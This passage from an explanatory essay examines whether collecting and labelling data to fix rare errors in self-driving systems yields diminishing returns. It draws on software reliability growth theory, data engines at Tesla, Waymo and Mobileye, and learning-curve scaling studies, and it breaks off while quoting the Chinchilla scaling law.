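# Diminishing returns from collecting data to fix rare errors in deployed machine learning

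## Repairing software and repairing a trained model

In machine learning, engineers fit a program's behaviour to examples instead of writing out the rules. Companies that deploy such systems, especially self-driving car firms, keep finding situations that the systems get wrong. They usually respond by collecting and labelling similar examples, adding them to the training set, retraining the system, then testing and redeploying it. The industry calls this repeated loop a data engine. It is unclear how far the loop can lower the rate of rare errors, and whether its returns shrink as they do when programmers remove faults from ordinary software one at a time.

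Many plans for safe deployment rely on releasing a system, monitoring it in use and patching failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), for example, includes field monitoring and corrective action in its reliability programme. If each round of patching improves safety less than the one before, such a plan can stall while rare and severe failures remain.

### A detector that misses people lying in the road

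A self-driving car uses a detector to find people in camera images. For each image, the detector outputs boxes, each with a score for how likely it is to contain a person, and the car treats every box that scores above some threshold as a person to avoid. The detector computes these boxes and scores using millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which nobody sets by hand. Annotators draw the correct boxes on a large collection of images, the training data, and an algorithm changes the parameters little by little to bring the detector's boxes closer to the annotators'. The result is called a trained model.

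Engineers evaluate the detector on test data, which are labelled images not used in training. The error rate is the share of cases it gets wrong. For this detector, the natural error rate to use is the miss rate, the share of people in the test images who get no box. The comparable figure on the road is the failure rate, the number of failures per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of use in which failures can appear, such as miles or hours. The two rates can differ a lot because the test images may not resemble what the detector encounters on the road.

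Keeping test data separate from training data takes care. The dataset behind *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) has 76,662 labelled images of people in an orange grove and an apple orchard, taken from video that researchers filmed from a tractor and a pickup truck. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a random split would put near-copies of training images into the test set. To avoid this, the researchers put all videos of the same person in the same outfit into the same split. About half of the data went to training, a quarter to validation (checking the detector while developers tune it) and a quarter to the final test.

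The same dataset includes the farm equivalent of a person lying in the road, someone who might be incapacitated and unable to move to safety. To cover such cases, its makers laid mannequins in the rows and filmed others as they fell. These unusual poses, together with people on ladders, made up about one seventeenth of the orange-grove data and one sixth of the apple-orchard data. A car fleet recording its ordinary driving would collect a far smaller share of unusual poses.

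An overall miss rate can hide the effect of this scarcity. Suppose that one in 10,000 people in a road test set is lying down, and that a detector misses all of them and 2% of everybody else. Its overall miss rate is 2.01%. If it detected people on the ground as well as it detects everybody else, the rate would be 2.00%, a difference no engineer would notice. Miss rates vary even among ordinary poses. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of several pedestrian detectors, found significantly higher miss rates for people standing with their legs aligned. It also found higher miss rates for people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, than for people seen from the front or back.

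A person lying in the road is only one of very many rare cases. Others include people in costume, people half out of a manhole and people carrying mattresses. Engineers call such a collection the long tail, meaning many situations that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of what a system meets. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, compares it with a lottery in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. A record of a million tickets will probably contain no grand prize, even though that is the outcome that matters most. Koopman adds that a rare case can consist entirely of familiar things. Pedestrians, poles and stop signs are all in the training data, but a car should stop and then go at a fixed stop sign, and wait at one held by a construction worker until the worker turns it.

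### What happens when programmers fix faults

People have been finding and fixing defects in ordinary software for much longer than in trained models. Software engineers distinguish a fault, which is a defect in the code, from a failure, which occurs when the program does something wrong. Hatton (2001), in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*, points out that every failure comes from at least one fault, but some faults never cause a failure in the program's lifetime. Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as people test and repair it.

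In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why this growth slows down. A program starts with a finite number of faults, some of which cause failures far more often than others. Programmers tend to find and remove those faults first. The remaining faults are harder to find because the program fails less often, and removing each one improves reliability less.

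A little mathematics makes this exact. Let fault i cause failures at a rate λ_i per hour for as long as it is in the program, and let programmers remove it for good the first time it shows. The chance that it is still there after t hours of testing is e^(−λ_i t), so the expected failure rate of the whole program is

λ(t) = Σ λ_i e^(−λ_i t).

By time t, a fault with a rate far above 1/t has almost certainly been removed, while one with a rate far below 1/t almost certainly remains but adds little to the expected failure rate. The most a single fault can add is about 0.37/t, when its rate is exactly 1/t.

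A program might have three faults. The first causes a failure every 10 hours, the second every 1,000 hours and the third every 100,000 hours. Testing reveals the first in about 10 hours, and fixing it cuts the failure rate from about 0.101 to 0.00101 per hour. The second takes about 1,000 hours to appear, and fixing it lowers the rate by only another 0.001 per hour. The third takes about 100,000 hours, or eleven years of continuous running, and fixing it lowers the rate by 0.00001 per hour.

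Real programs have many faults with a wide spread of rates. Brady, Anderson and Ball showed in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* that in a large system the exponential terms then add up to roughly k/t, where k is a constant, over a wide range of t. This result is closely related to Duane's law, a rule of thumb from hardware testing. It means that making a program ten times more reliable takes ten times the total testing. Under assumptions that Brady and colleagues regard as often reasonable, no random testing does better, and some does worse. Littlewood and Strigini tabulate the testing of a command and control system in which the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total test time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units. Almost twelve times the testing gave less than four times the reliability. These figures come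 from one program and one statistical model, though Littlewood and Strigini say they have consistently seen the same pattern in their own work.

The classic measurement is Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM software, based on errors that customers reported from 1975 through 1980. By Hatton's account, around 2% of the faults caused most of the failures, and about a third were so rare that each would cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, gives the same figure in months (60,000), but describes the third as a share of customers' reports rather than of faults.

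A count of repairs is therefore a poor guide to reliability. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe two releases of a large commercial system in which almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that later had almost no failures in operation. They explain that testers had probably worked hardest on those modules. A long list of closed bug reports may reflect where people looked more than what faults remain.

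### What changes when the repair is made of data

Fixing a failure involves two steps. Discovery is learning that a kind of failure exists, and resolution is changing the system so that the failure stops. Code and trained models differ in resolution, but discovery in the field works much the same way for both. Engineers discover frequent failures first, and rare ones take longer. If a car meets a person lying in the road once in a million miles, it takes about a million miles of driving to find out that the detector misses such people.

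A programmer with a hand-written detector might find a line that rejects every box wider than it is tall, and delete it. A trained detector can behave the same way without any such line, because nearly everyone in its training images was upright and the preference for tall boxes is spread over its parameters. *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, an essay about chatbots for general readers, makes the strong claim that bad behaviour comes from the combined effect of large parts of the training data, that nobody can deduce which parts, and that developers mostly respond by retraining with more data. Engineers working on a car's detector are somewhat better off, since they can at least count the people on the ground in their training set, but they are still guessing at the cause. In the orange grove, tall weeds hid much of the mannequins on the ground, so a detector that missed them might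 have had trouble with the pose, the weeds or both, and each diagnosis calls for different pictures.

Deleting the faulty line ends that failure completely, but adding new pictures may only make a failure less frequent. Adding 2,000 images of people on the ground might lower the miss rate for such people from 60% to 15%, and a second batch might lower it to 8%. Engineers can only estimate these rates from a sample. If the retrained detector finds all of 300 people on the ground in a fresh test, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), and this limit applies only to people who resemble those in the test.

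Retraining can also change every other behaviour, because the same parameters serve all cases. The new model may detect the person on the ground but miss a cyclist whom the old one detected. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the model got right before the update and wrong after it. Pan and colleagues, who treat retraining as the counterpart of a software repair, warn that evidence about reliability is no longer valid once the model changes. Software fixes can also fail, although the essay on chatbots says that a software bug, once fixed, stays fixed. Hatton cites experiments in which one correction in seven was itself faulty, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. Still, a programmer can usually work out which parts of a program a changed line affects, whereas engineers who retrain a network must rely mostly on tests.

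Despite these drawbacks, collecting data has one large advantage over fixing code. A batch of images may resolve many related failures at once, including some that nobody has discovered. Pictures of people lying across the lane may also help the model handle people lying along it, someone crouching to change a tyre, or a fallen cyclist. A code fix seldom does as much unless the faulty line caused all of those failures. If data fixes generalise this widely, the failure rate could fall faster than if each failure had to be fixed separately.

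Specialists disagree about how much improvement to expect. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) expect a car's learned parts to improve with testing experience. They fit software reliability growth models to 51 months of disengagement data from the self-driving firm Waymo. A disengagement is an exit from autonomous mode during road testing, and they caution that fewer disengagements do not prove a car is safer. Koopman is more pessimistic. He writes that retraining on a known failure sometimes does not work, and he suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which training shapes the whole path from sensors to driving, though he calls this speculation. A data fix can affect more cases than a code fix but can also achieve less, so the analogy with software is not enough to predict how much a data fix will help.

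### Three meanings of "flattening"

People who say that progress is flattening may mean that each new example helps less than the last, that error will not fall any further, or that the next tenfold improvement costs too much. The following sections test for each of these. The table uses an invented detector to show how they differ. In the middle column, every fourfold increase in training images halves the miss rate. The right-hand column starts at the same miss rate, but more data cannot remove 1.5 percentage points of it.

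| Training images | Miss rate, no floor | Miss rate, floor at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 40,000 | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| 160,000 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 640,000 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 2,560,000 | 0.5% | 1.9% |

The absolute gains in the middle column shrink. The first 30,000 extra images remove four percentage points of error, and the last 1.9 million remove half a point. Each fourfold increase in images still halves the remaining error, even though the curve looks flat on an ordinary chart. This proportional fall is often what matters for safety, because going from 1.0% to 0.5% halves the number of people the car fails to see.

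A floor is the error that remains however much data of the same kind is added. As a system approaches its floor, each fourfold increase in data removes a smaller share of the error. In the right-hand column, the first increase removes 41% and the last only 18%. Early on, the two columns are hard to tell apart, particularly with a small test set. Floors can come from wrong labels or from images that do not contain enough information. The orchard dataset's baseline set excludes people who were less than 30% visible, because even human viewers often could not identify them without the surrounding frames.

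Even if the miss rate has no floor, rising cost can stop a project. In the middle column, cutting the miss rate tenfold takes a hundred times as many images, so going from 8% to 0.8% takes a million images and reaching 0.08% takes a hundred million. The price of each useful image may also rise, because the remaining failures involve scenes that a fleet rarely encounters. If a fleet encounters one person on the ground per million miles, collecting a thousand new examples would take a billion miles of driving. Engineers can stage the scene with mannequins for far less money, but this helps only if what the detector learns from mannequins carries over to people.

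## How a data engine finds failures and turns them into training data

When a car's detector misses a person lying in the road and the human driver brakes in time, the failure has to pass through every step of the data engine before the detector improves. A failure can get lost at any step. Companies divide the work between people and software differently, but the steps are much the same.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What it can miss |
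|---|---|---|---|
| Finding failures | Driving data from the fleet | Clips in which the model probably went wrong | Errors that leave no visible trace in the data |
| Retrieval | A few such clips | Many similar clips | Scenes that look different but fail for the same reason |
| Labelling | Unlabelled clips | Correct boxes, or a better way to drive | Objects that the labellers also overlook |
| Retraining | Old and new training data | A model with new parameters | Side effects on other behaviour |
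| Regression tests | The new model and stored test cases | A list of what now works and what broke | Anything outside the stored cases |
| Release | Test results | A decision, then a fleet running the new model | Failures too rare to show up in the tests |

The first step limits all the others, because software can flag an error automatically only if it has something to compare the detector's output with, such as the driver's braking, a second sensor or the next few seconds of video. If the detector and the radar both miss a person and the driver steers gently around them, the recording looks like ordinary driving and nobody examines it.

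### Tesla's triggers

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described the company's data engine in talks between 2019 and 2021. In an early version, reported by InsideEVs, engineers kept adding the errors they noticed to the training set and retraining the network until it was accurate enough.

*Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes how Tesla collected training images of obstructed stop signs. Engineers used the images they already had to train a model that finds such signs, then sent it to the fleet to collect more, and got back tens of thousands. For a model like this, missing a sign is worse than raising a false alarm, because annotators can discard false alarms but never see the signs it misses.

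By 2021, Tesla's cars had 221 triggers, which are rules for deciding which moments of driving to save. All were written by hand, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*, a write-up of a conference talk. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), some fired when two cameras gave conflicting readings, or when the cameras' readings conflicted with the radar's. Others detected situations that engineers expected to be hard, such as tunnel entrances or cars with objects on the roof.

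Tesla tested each new network in shadow mode, running it in customers' cars without letting it control them. Software compared the network's output with the older network's output, the radar data and the driver's behaviour. Engineers corrected the errors this exposed, added similar examples to the dataset and turned wrong predictions into tests for later versions. After seven rounds, the dataset held one million 10-second videos with six billion labelled objects. The videos totalled only about 2,800 hours, a tiny sample of the fleet's driving.

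Karpathy doubted that anyone could automate writing triggers. He said that a general rule would not match the ways the network fails, and that it takes a person to guess that tunnels might be a problem. Finding failures therefore depends on what engineers can imagine, at least for scenes where the sensors agree. The two write-ups don't give an error rate for each round, so we can't tell whether the later of Tesla's seven rounds achieved less than the earlier ones.

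Tesla has since replaced its separate detection and planning software with one network that turns camera video into driving commands. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, the company's vice-president of AI, still lists explicit triggers among Tesla's ways of collecting data, along with small networks that look for particular scenarios and a constant comparison of the model's predictions with what then happened. The comparison doesn't require anyone to think of a scenario, such as tunnels, in advance. Tesla also reruns old failures through new networks. In one example from the talk, the original software passed rather close to a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a car, and the newer network starts moving over much earlier.

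### Labelling with software

A million clips are no use for this kind of training until they are labelled. Tesla did much of the labelling with networks too large and slow to run in a car. Because these networks worked on recordings, they could use later frames to label earlier ones. A dark patch 80 metres away may be unrecognisable in one frame but obviously a person four seconds later. Radar data provided a further check, and people cleaned up the labels.

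Meta has published a more detailed account of such a system outside driving, in *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025). The SAM 3 model outlines every object in a picture that matches a short phrase, such as "striped cat". To build its training data, one AI model proposes phrases for each picture and another draws the outlines. Annotators then check whether the outlines are good and, separately, whether any matching object has no outline. People manually correct the pictures that fail the second check.

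At first people did all the checking, which produced 4.3 million pairs of pictures and phrases. Meta then used the human decisions to train AI verifiers, which roughly doubled the speed of the process and let people focus on the hardest cases. The second phase added 122 million pairs. During that phase and the third, Meta retrained SAM 3 thirteen times, each time searching for pictures that the current version got wrong.

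When Meta moved to new kinds of pictures, the verifier that judged outlines worked without further training, but the one that looked for missing objects needed more human examples. The second verifier is the more important one for a car, because missing a person is far worse than drawing a box slightly too large.

In *AIDE*, Liang, Su and colleagues (2024) tried to automate the whole loop for detecting objects on the road. Their system uses models that handle both images and text to find problems, select data and label it, and then checks the retrained detector on generated scenarios. They compared it with OWL-v2, a general detector that looks for whatever object a text describes, using average precision, which rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false boxes. Without any human labels, AIDE scored 2.3 points higher on categories that were new to the detector and 8.9 points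 higher on familiar ones. One round of checking, in which people labelled cases that the detector got wrong, added another 2.2 points on the new categories. These results come from existing driving datasets, and a gain in average precision does not show how many collisions would be avoided.

### Waymo's critic

Waymo carries passengers in cars with no driver, so it can't rely on a driver's braking to reveal mistakes. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a December 2025 post by Waymo, describes instead using the Critic, a set of AI models that scan driving logs for anything unsafe, unlawful or clumsy. For each event they flag, Waymo generates better ways of driving through the same scene and uses them as training data. It then tests the retrained driving model in simulation, where the Critic checks that the problem is gone. Waymo says it releases the new version only after a separate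 safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

A label in this loop is therefore an example of how the car should have driven. If a car passed half a metre from a person on the ground, the new example might show it slowing down and leaving two metres. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, adds reports from riders and the public as another way to find failures, and automatic labelling as a step before retraining.

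The outside reports, such as a pedestrian's complaint, matter because they don't depend on the large model from which the Critic, the simulator and the driving model all derive. Waymo presents this shared origin as a strength because improving the large model benefits all three, but they could also inherit its blind spots. If the large model never learned to recognise a person under a tarpaulin, the car might drive at the tarpaulin, the Critic might not flag the mistake, and the simulator might never include such a scene in a test. Neither post gives a figure for how much poor driving the Critic overlooks.

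Waymo's cars also have a separate validation layer that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. The layer stays in place from one model version to the next, so it still checks the paths of a model that retraining has made worse in some respect. However, it can only check paths against the scene as the car perceives it. It would block a path that runs through a detected person, but it may be of little help if none of the car's sensors or models detected the person.

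### Mobileye's named scenarios

A critic or trigger flags individual events, but engineers still have to work out what kind of failure each one is an example of. In May 2026, Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, announced an AI agent for this called Meteor. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes how Meteor tries to name the kind of failure and then tests whether the name is right.

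Meteor works on a searchable archive of driving video. A model that handles images and text has described each clip in about 120 words and scored it for things like visibility and rarity. An agent starts from a case in the training set that the current driving software gets wrong, and proposes a cause. In one example, the detector seems to need to see a head, a torso and legs, and scores people too low when their legs are hidden. The agent turns this into searches such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood", retrieves the matching clips and runs the detector on them. If the detector does clearly worse on these clips than on average, Meteor accepts them as a real class of failure and passes examples to training. If not, it treats the original case as a chance error.

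The two authors also propose a different target for training. Let x be an input, y the correct answer, f_θ the model with parameters θ, and ℓ the loss, a number for how wrong the model's output is. Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes the average loss over all the data as small as possible:

min_θ E_{(x,y)∼D} [ℓ(f_θ(x), y)].

Here D is the distribution of the training data and E is the average. Mobileye's alternative, scenario boosting, is

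min_θ max_s E_{(x,y)∼G(s)} [ℓ(f_θ(x), y)].

Each s is a scenario that the agent can describe in words, and G(s) supplies variations of it. Meteor searches for the scenario with the highest average loss, training reduces that loss, and then both steps repeat.

Suppose that the earlier detector, which misses 2% of upright people and all of the one in 10,000 who are lying down, is retrained. Its miss rate falls to 15% for people lying down but rises to 2.02% for everybody else. The overall miss rate rises from 2.010% to 2.021%, so the new detector is worse by the ordinary measure but much better by Mobileye's, because the miss rate in the worst scenario has fallen from 100% to 15%.

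Among a million people, though, the new detector misses 85 fewer who are lying down and about 200 more who are upright. Whether that is an improvement depends on how dangerous each kind of miss is, and the formula includes neither frequency nor severity. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that a long average time between failures is still necessary but not enough, since a car that fails every time it meets a fallen motorcyclist can still have a good average.

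Averaging the miss rate within each scenario protects against bad labels. If training focused on the single worst example, one mislabeled picture could absorb all the effort, which is a known weakness of boosting, the older method that inspired this one. In a scenario with 200 pictures, one wrong label changes the miss rate by half a percentage point.

Meteor deliberately ignores "black swans", combinations of conditions so unusual that they will practically never recur, according to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026). The agent also finds only failures it can describe in words. If a network failed on some mixture of texture and contrast that no search phrase picks out, the retrieved clips would look fine and Meteor would wrongly dismiss the failure. Mobileye's posts explain the method and its rationale, including a theorem on why rare cases slow learning down, but they don't report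 failure rates before and after its use.

### Generating the rare scenes

Even a large archive may hold only a handful of clips of people lying in the road. Mobileye uses a simulator called Genario to make more. It takes a failure that Meteor has confirmed and generates artificial video of it at night, in snow, or with the obstacle moved or reshaped. Labeling this video takes almost no extra work, because the software that places a person in the scene already has the person's position.

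*World Engine* (2026), a project tested partly on Huawei's driving system, provides the most detailed measurements of how much such scenes help. It starts with a planner, a network that chooses the car's path, trained to imitate human driving in about 50,000 recorded scenes. The researchers ran this planner on the same scenes and kept the 5,340 in which its chosen path hit something or left the road. They rebuilt these in three dimensions so that a simulated camera could view them from new positions. A second model changed how the surrounding traffic behaved, for instance by making a neighbouring car cut in.

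The planner was then trained in these scenes by reinforcement learning, in which it tried out actions and learned from a score that rewarded safety, comfort and progress along the route. To keep its ordinary driving from getting worse, the researchers mixed in real recordings and penalised the planner for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The result was tested on 288 difficult scenes kept out of training. A run counted as a success if the car went four seconds without colliding or leaving the road. All the figures in this table come from simulation.

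| Extra training after the first planner | Success rate | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Ordinary recordings | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Recordings of difficult scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Generated scenes, replayed | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Generated scenes that react to the car | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| The same, with new traffic behaviour | 88.9% | 47.7 |

In the third row, the simplest kind of data engine collected the scenes that went wrong and trained on them again, which did not improve the success rate. It raised an overall score for driving quality by 12 points when the researchers only compared the planner's proposed paths with the recordings, but by less than 2 points when the planner steered the car and had to continue from wherever it ended up. Generated replays raised the success rate a lot, but the car made much less progress. The full method cut failures from 26.3% to 11.1%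 without that loss of progress. Its success rate was higher than that of the replays by only about five scenes out of 288, so the main reason to prefer it is the car's progress.

The full method also beat a planner that had learned from twice as many recorded scenes. Extrapolating from their data, the researchers estimate that recordings alone would need to grow about tenfold to match it (one of their captions says fourteenfold). Two features of the test make this result less impressive. The method's planner was trained and tested in the same simulator, so it may have learned some of the simulator's peculiarities. The scenes were also not very rare, since the 5,340 training cases were about a tenth of all the scenes searched, which makes them far more common than something a car meets once in a million miles.

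A trial with Huawei's system started from a much stronger model, trained on 80,000 hours of driving. In simulation, the extra training reduced collisions with vehicles cutting in by 45.5%, collisions at intersections by 24.1%, and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8%. It also reduced moving-object collisions in ordinary scenes by 13.2%. Among the rare scenes, collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell least, and the researchers say their traffic model is particularly weak at imitating them.

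The road test was far too short to confirm any of this. Over about 200 kilometres in Shanghai, the safety driver intervened once with the old model and never with the new one. With no interventions in 200 kilometres, the true rate could still be as high as one every 67 kilometres, at 95% confidence.

The method is meant to run as a loop, but all the published gains come from a single round. When the smaller planner went through several rounds, its driving tended to become unstable, probably because it had too little capacity to absorb new corrections without disturbing what it had already learned. The paper leaves open whether larger models would remain stable.

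### What the road still has to supply

Once engineers know which failure they are looking for, generated scenes can do much of the remaining work. They can replace retrieval when the archive has no more examples, they come already labeled, and they can supply a regression test with hundreds of versions of one failure. They are less useful for discovering failures. *World Engine* acknowledges that it can find only failures already in its recordings, and Genario needs Meteor to supply a failure before it can generate variations.

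Waymo is trying to get past this limit by building its newest simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied collection of videos, so that it can produce situations no Waymo car has recorded (Waymo, 2026). Such a simulator might well generate a construction worker holding a stop sign even if nobody had driven past one. Waymo says simulation lets it discover some very rare events before its cars meet them.

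Waymo insists that nothing replaces driverless miles, because human drivers and simulators may hide the situations that cause trouble. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* notes that this argument suits the firm with the longest record of driverless miles. That is a fair warning, but the argument still has some force. A simulator can show that a car would hit a person lying under a tarpaulin, but not how often people lie under tarpaulins, which engineers need to know to turn a miss rate into a failure rate per mile.

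Real encounters are also the only direct check that a fix learned from artificial people works on real ones, but they are rare. If cars encounter one person on the ground per million miles, they would have to drive 300 million miles to encounter the 300 people needed to show a miss rate below 1%. As of August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven a little over 200 million miles in total without a driver.

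## Learning curves: how error falls as training data grows

However a data engine gets its examples, how much they help depends on the system's learning curve, which plots a model's error against the amount of its training data. Researchers usually describe the curve with a short formula:

error = floor + c × n^(−a).

Here n is the number of training examples, and the floor is the error that more data of the same kind does not remove. The constant c scales the rest of the error, and the learning exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as n grows. The invented pedestrian detector in the first section follows this formula with a = 0.5. In the column without a floor, c is 8, so 10,000 images give an error of 8/√10,000, or 8%. In the column with a floor of 1.5%, c is 6.5.

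Without a floor, the formula is a power law, so multiplying n by a fixed factor always multiplies the error by a fixed factor. Taking logarithms gives log(error) = log c − a log n, which is a straight line with slope −a on a chart with logarithmic axes. With a floor, the line flattens as n grows.

### Three regions

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), an early study from Baidu, shows how widely the exponent varies. The team drew random samples from datasets for translation, text prediction, image recognition and speech recognition, roughly doubling the sample size at every step. They then searched for the model size that worked best on each sample. Their networks are long obsolete, but researchers still use their division of the curve into three regions.

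With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, this lasted until the networks had about 25 pictures per category. In the power-law region that follows, each new example teaches the model something about cases it has not seen. Finally the curve levels off at the floor. Hestness and colleagues reached a floor only on toy problems.

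Some of their curves flattened anyway, because the model was too small. A speech recogniser with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while larger models kept improving. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that error has reached its floor until someone has tried a larger model.

The table gives their exponents for the power-law region. The last two columns follow from the exponents, assuming the error does not level off at a floor.

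| Task and measure | a | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, right answer not in top five guesses | 0.488 | 4 times | 110 times |
| Images, first guess wrong | 0.309 | 9 times | 1,700 times |
| Speech, characters wrong | 0.299 | 10 times | 2,200 times |
| Translation, words or word pieces wrong | 0.128 | 220 times | 65 million times |
| Predicting the next character, loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times | 48 billion times |
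| Predicting the next word, loss | 0.066 | 39,000 times | about 10^15 times |

In general, cutting the error tenfold takes 10^(1/a) times as much data. That is 100 times as much when the exponent a is 0.5, about 2,150 times at 0.3 and ten billion times at 0.1, so a modest mistake about the exponent can make an estimate of the data needed badly wrong. The exponent also depends on how one counts errors. The two image rows come from the same networks and the same pictures, and differ only in what counts as an error.

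Existing theory mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, far steeper than nearly all those in the table. Better network designs lowered the whole curve without changing its slope, and two very different designs for predicting words had almost exactly the same exponent. A better design is still useful, especially when a is small. One that cuts error by 20% has the same effect as doubling the data at a = 0.3, or increasing it ninefold at a = 0.1. Further cuts still require the same proportional increase in data as before.

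Applying these curves to a data engine requires caution for two reasons. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of the field, calls the power law only a good candidate, because few studies had tested it statistically against other formulas. Baidu also drew its samples at random, so the mixture of examples stayed the same as the samples grew. A data engine changes the mixture on purpose, and its curve may be steeper.

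### Half a million hours of driving at Waymo

In 2025 two self-driving companies published learning curves for models that predict traffic and plan a car's path. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, which they round to 500,000. Their model receives five seconds of traffic history and predicts the movements of eight road users over the next 11 seconds. Its input is a summary of positions, speeds, road lines and traffic lights instead of camera images.

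A developer with a fixed budget of computation can train a large model on few examples or a small model on many. The Waymo team trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, at seven budgets and found the best split for each. With C for computation, N for parameters and D for training examples, the best choices grew as

N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44.

With ten times the computation, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving models were about one-fiftieth the size of language models trained with the same computation, so driving needs far more data per parameter. The team suspects this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of it to learn the less common manoeuvres.

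When model and data grew together in this way, the training loss fell roughly as a power law of computation, but the points curved, and a power law plus a floor fitted them clearly better. Baniodeh and colleagues don't know whether this floor comes from unpredictable traffic or from their own set-up. Their examples overlapped heavily, since they cut a new one from the same recording every 1.5 seconds, and their summary of the scene leaves a lot out. The fitted law relates loss to computation, so it can't be used to work out how much extra driving data alone would help.

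The most useful result for safety comes from simulation, where the team adapted the models to steer a car for 30 seconds at a time. A run failed if the car caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver did. Failures fell as computation grew, in much the same pattern as the loss. Earlier studies had often found that models with better predictions on recordings did not drive better. The team thinks better prediction went with better driving here because they changed only the scale of the models, whereas the earlier studies compared different designs.

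Waymo's blog post about the study, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, concludes that more data and computation can improve real-world driving, and that developers can begin to know this with certainty. The team is more cautious in the paper. It considers the budgets tested, which span little more than two orders of magnitude, too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving performance, and a parabola fitted one group of measures better. The failure count also includes cars whose only fault was hesitating too much, so it is not a crash rate.

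### DriveGPT

The self-driving company Cruise varied the amount of data directly. Huang, Wolff and colleagues (2025), in *DriveGPT*, trained models with between 1.5 million and 1.4 billion parameters on up to 120 million segments of human driving. Leaving out the smallest model, they fitted

log(loss) = 2.663 − 0.102 × log(D),

which is a power law with a ≈ 0.10 and no floor. They estimate that lowering their best loss by another 10% would take 350 million more segments, almost quadrupling the dataset, and that lowering it by 20% would take 1.4 billion more. Larger models helped only when there was enough data to go with them. With 21 million segments or fewer, model size hardly affected the loss, and with all 120 million the gains stopped at around 100 million parameters.

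They also used a model with 26 million parameters to measure how often the planned paths left the road or hit another road user. Every figure in the table is relative to the smallest dataset, and the loss column comes from the fitted formula.

| Training segments | Loss | Paths that leave the road | Paths that collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 21 million | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
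| 85 million | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 120 million | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The loss fell by a third while collisions fell by 80%. Most of the drop in collisions came early. Going from 2.2 to 21 million segments cut collisions by 73%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.58. Going from 21 to 120 million cut the remaining collisions by 27%, an exponent of only about 0.18. This slowdown may mean that collisions were nearing a floor or that the model was too small for the larger datasets, but four measurements are too few to tell which.

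These collisions were hypothetical, identified by software that compared planned paths with the positions of other road users. Huang and colleagues also used a small version of the model to drive a real car through dense traffic, but they present examples of good driving rather than a failure rate.

Other driving studies disagree on the shape of the curve. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) reports that Zheng and colleagues found a power law, while Naumann and colleagues found gains that grow roughly with the logarithm of the data. The two curves look similar over a short range but give very different forecasts, because on a logarithmic curve error falls by a fixed amount with every doubling of the data and would eventually reach zero. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that Zheng's group gained more from extra rare scenarios than from random ones, which is some evidence that a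 chosen mixture of data can reduce error more than the same amount of random data.

### Would safe driving take 10^40 times the data?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye use learning exponents to argue that scale alone is a hopelessly slow route to safe driving. They suppose that a = 0.1 and that error has to fall from 10^(−2) to 10^(−6), a factor of 10^4. The data must then grow by a factor of

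(10^4)^(1/0.1) = 10^40.

The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends almost entirely on the exponent. Exponents below 0.1 have been described as typical of "Chinchilla and its many cousins". Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, go further and attribute an exponent below 0.1 to the Chinchilla law itself.

That is not what the Chinchilla paper reports. Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues, gives the law behind it as

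loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

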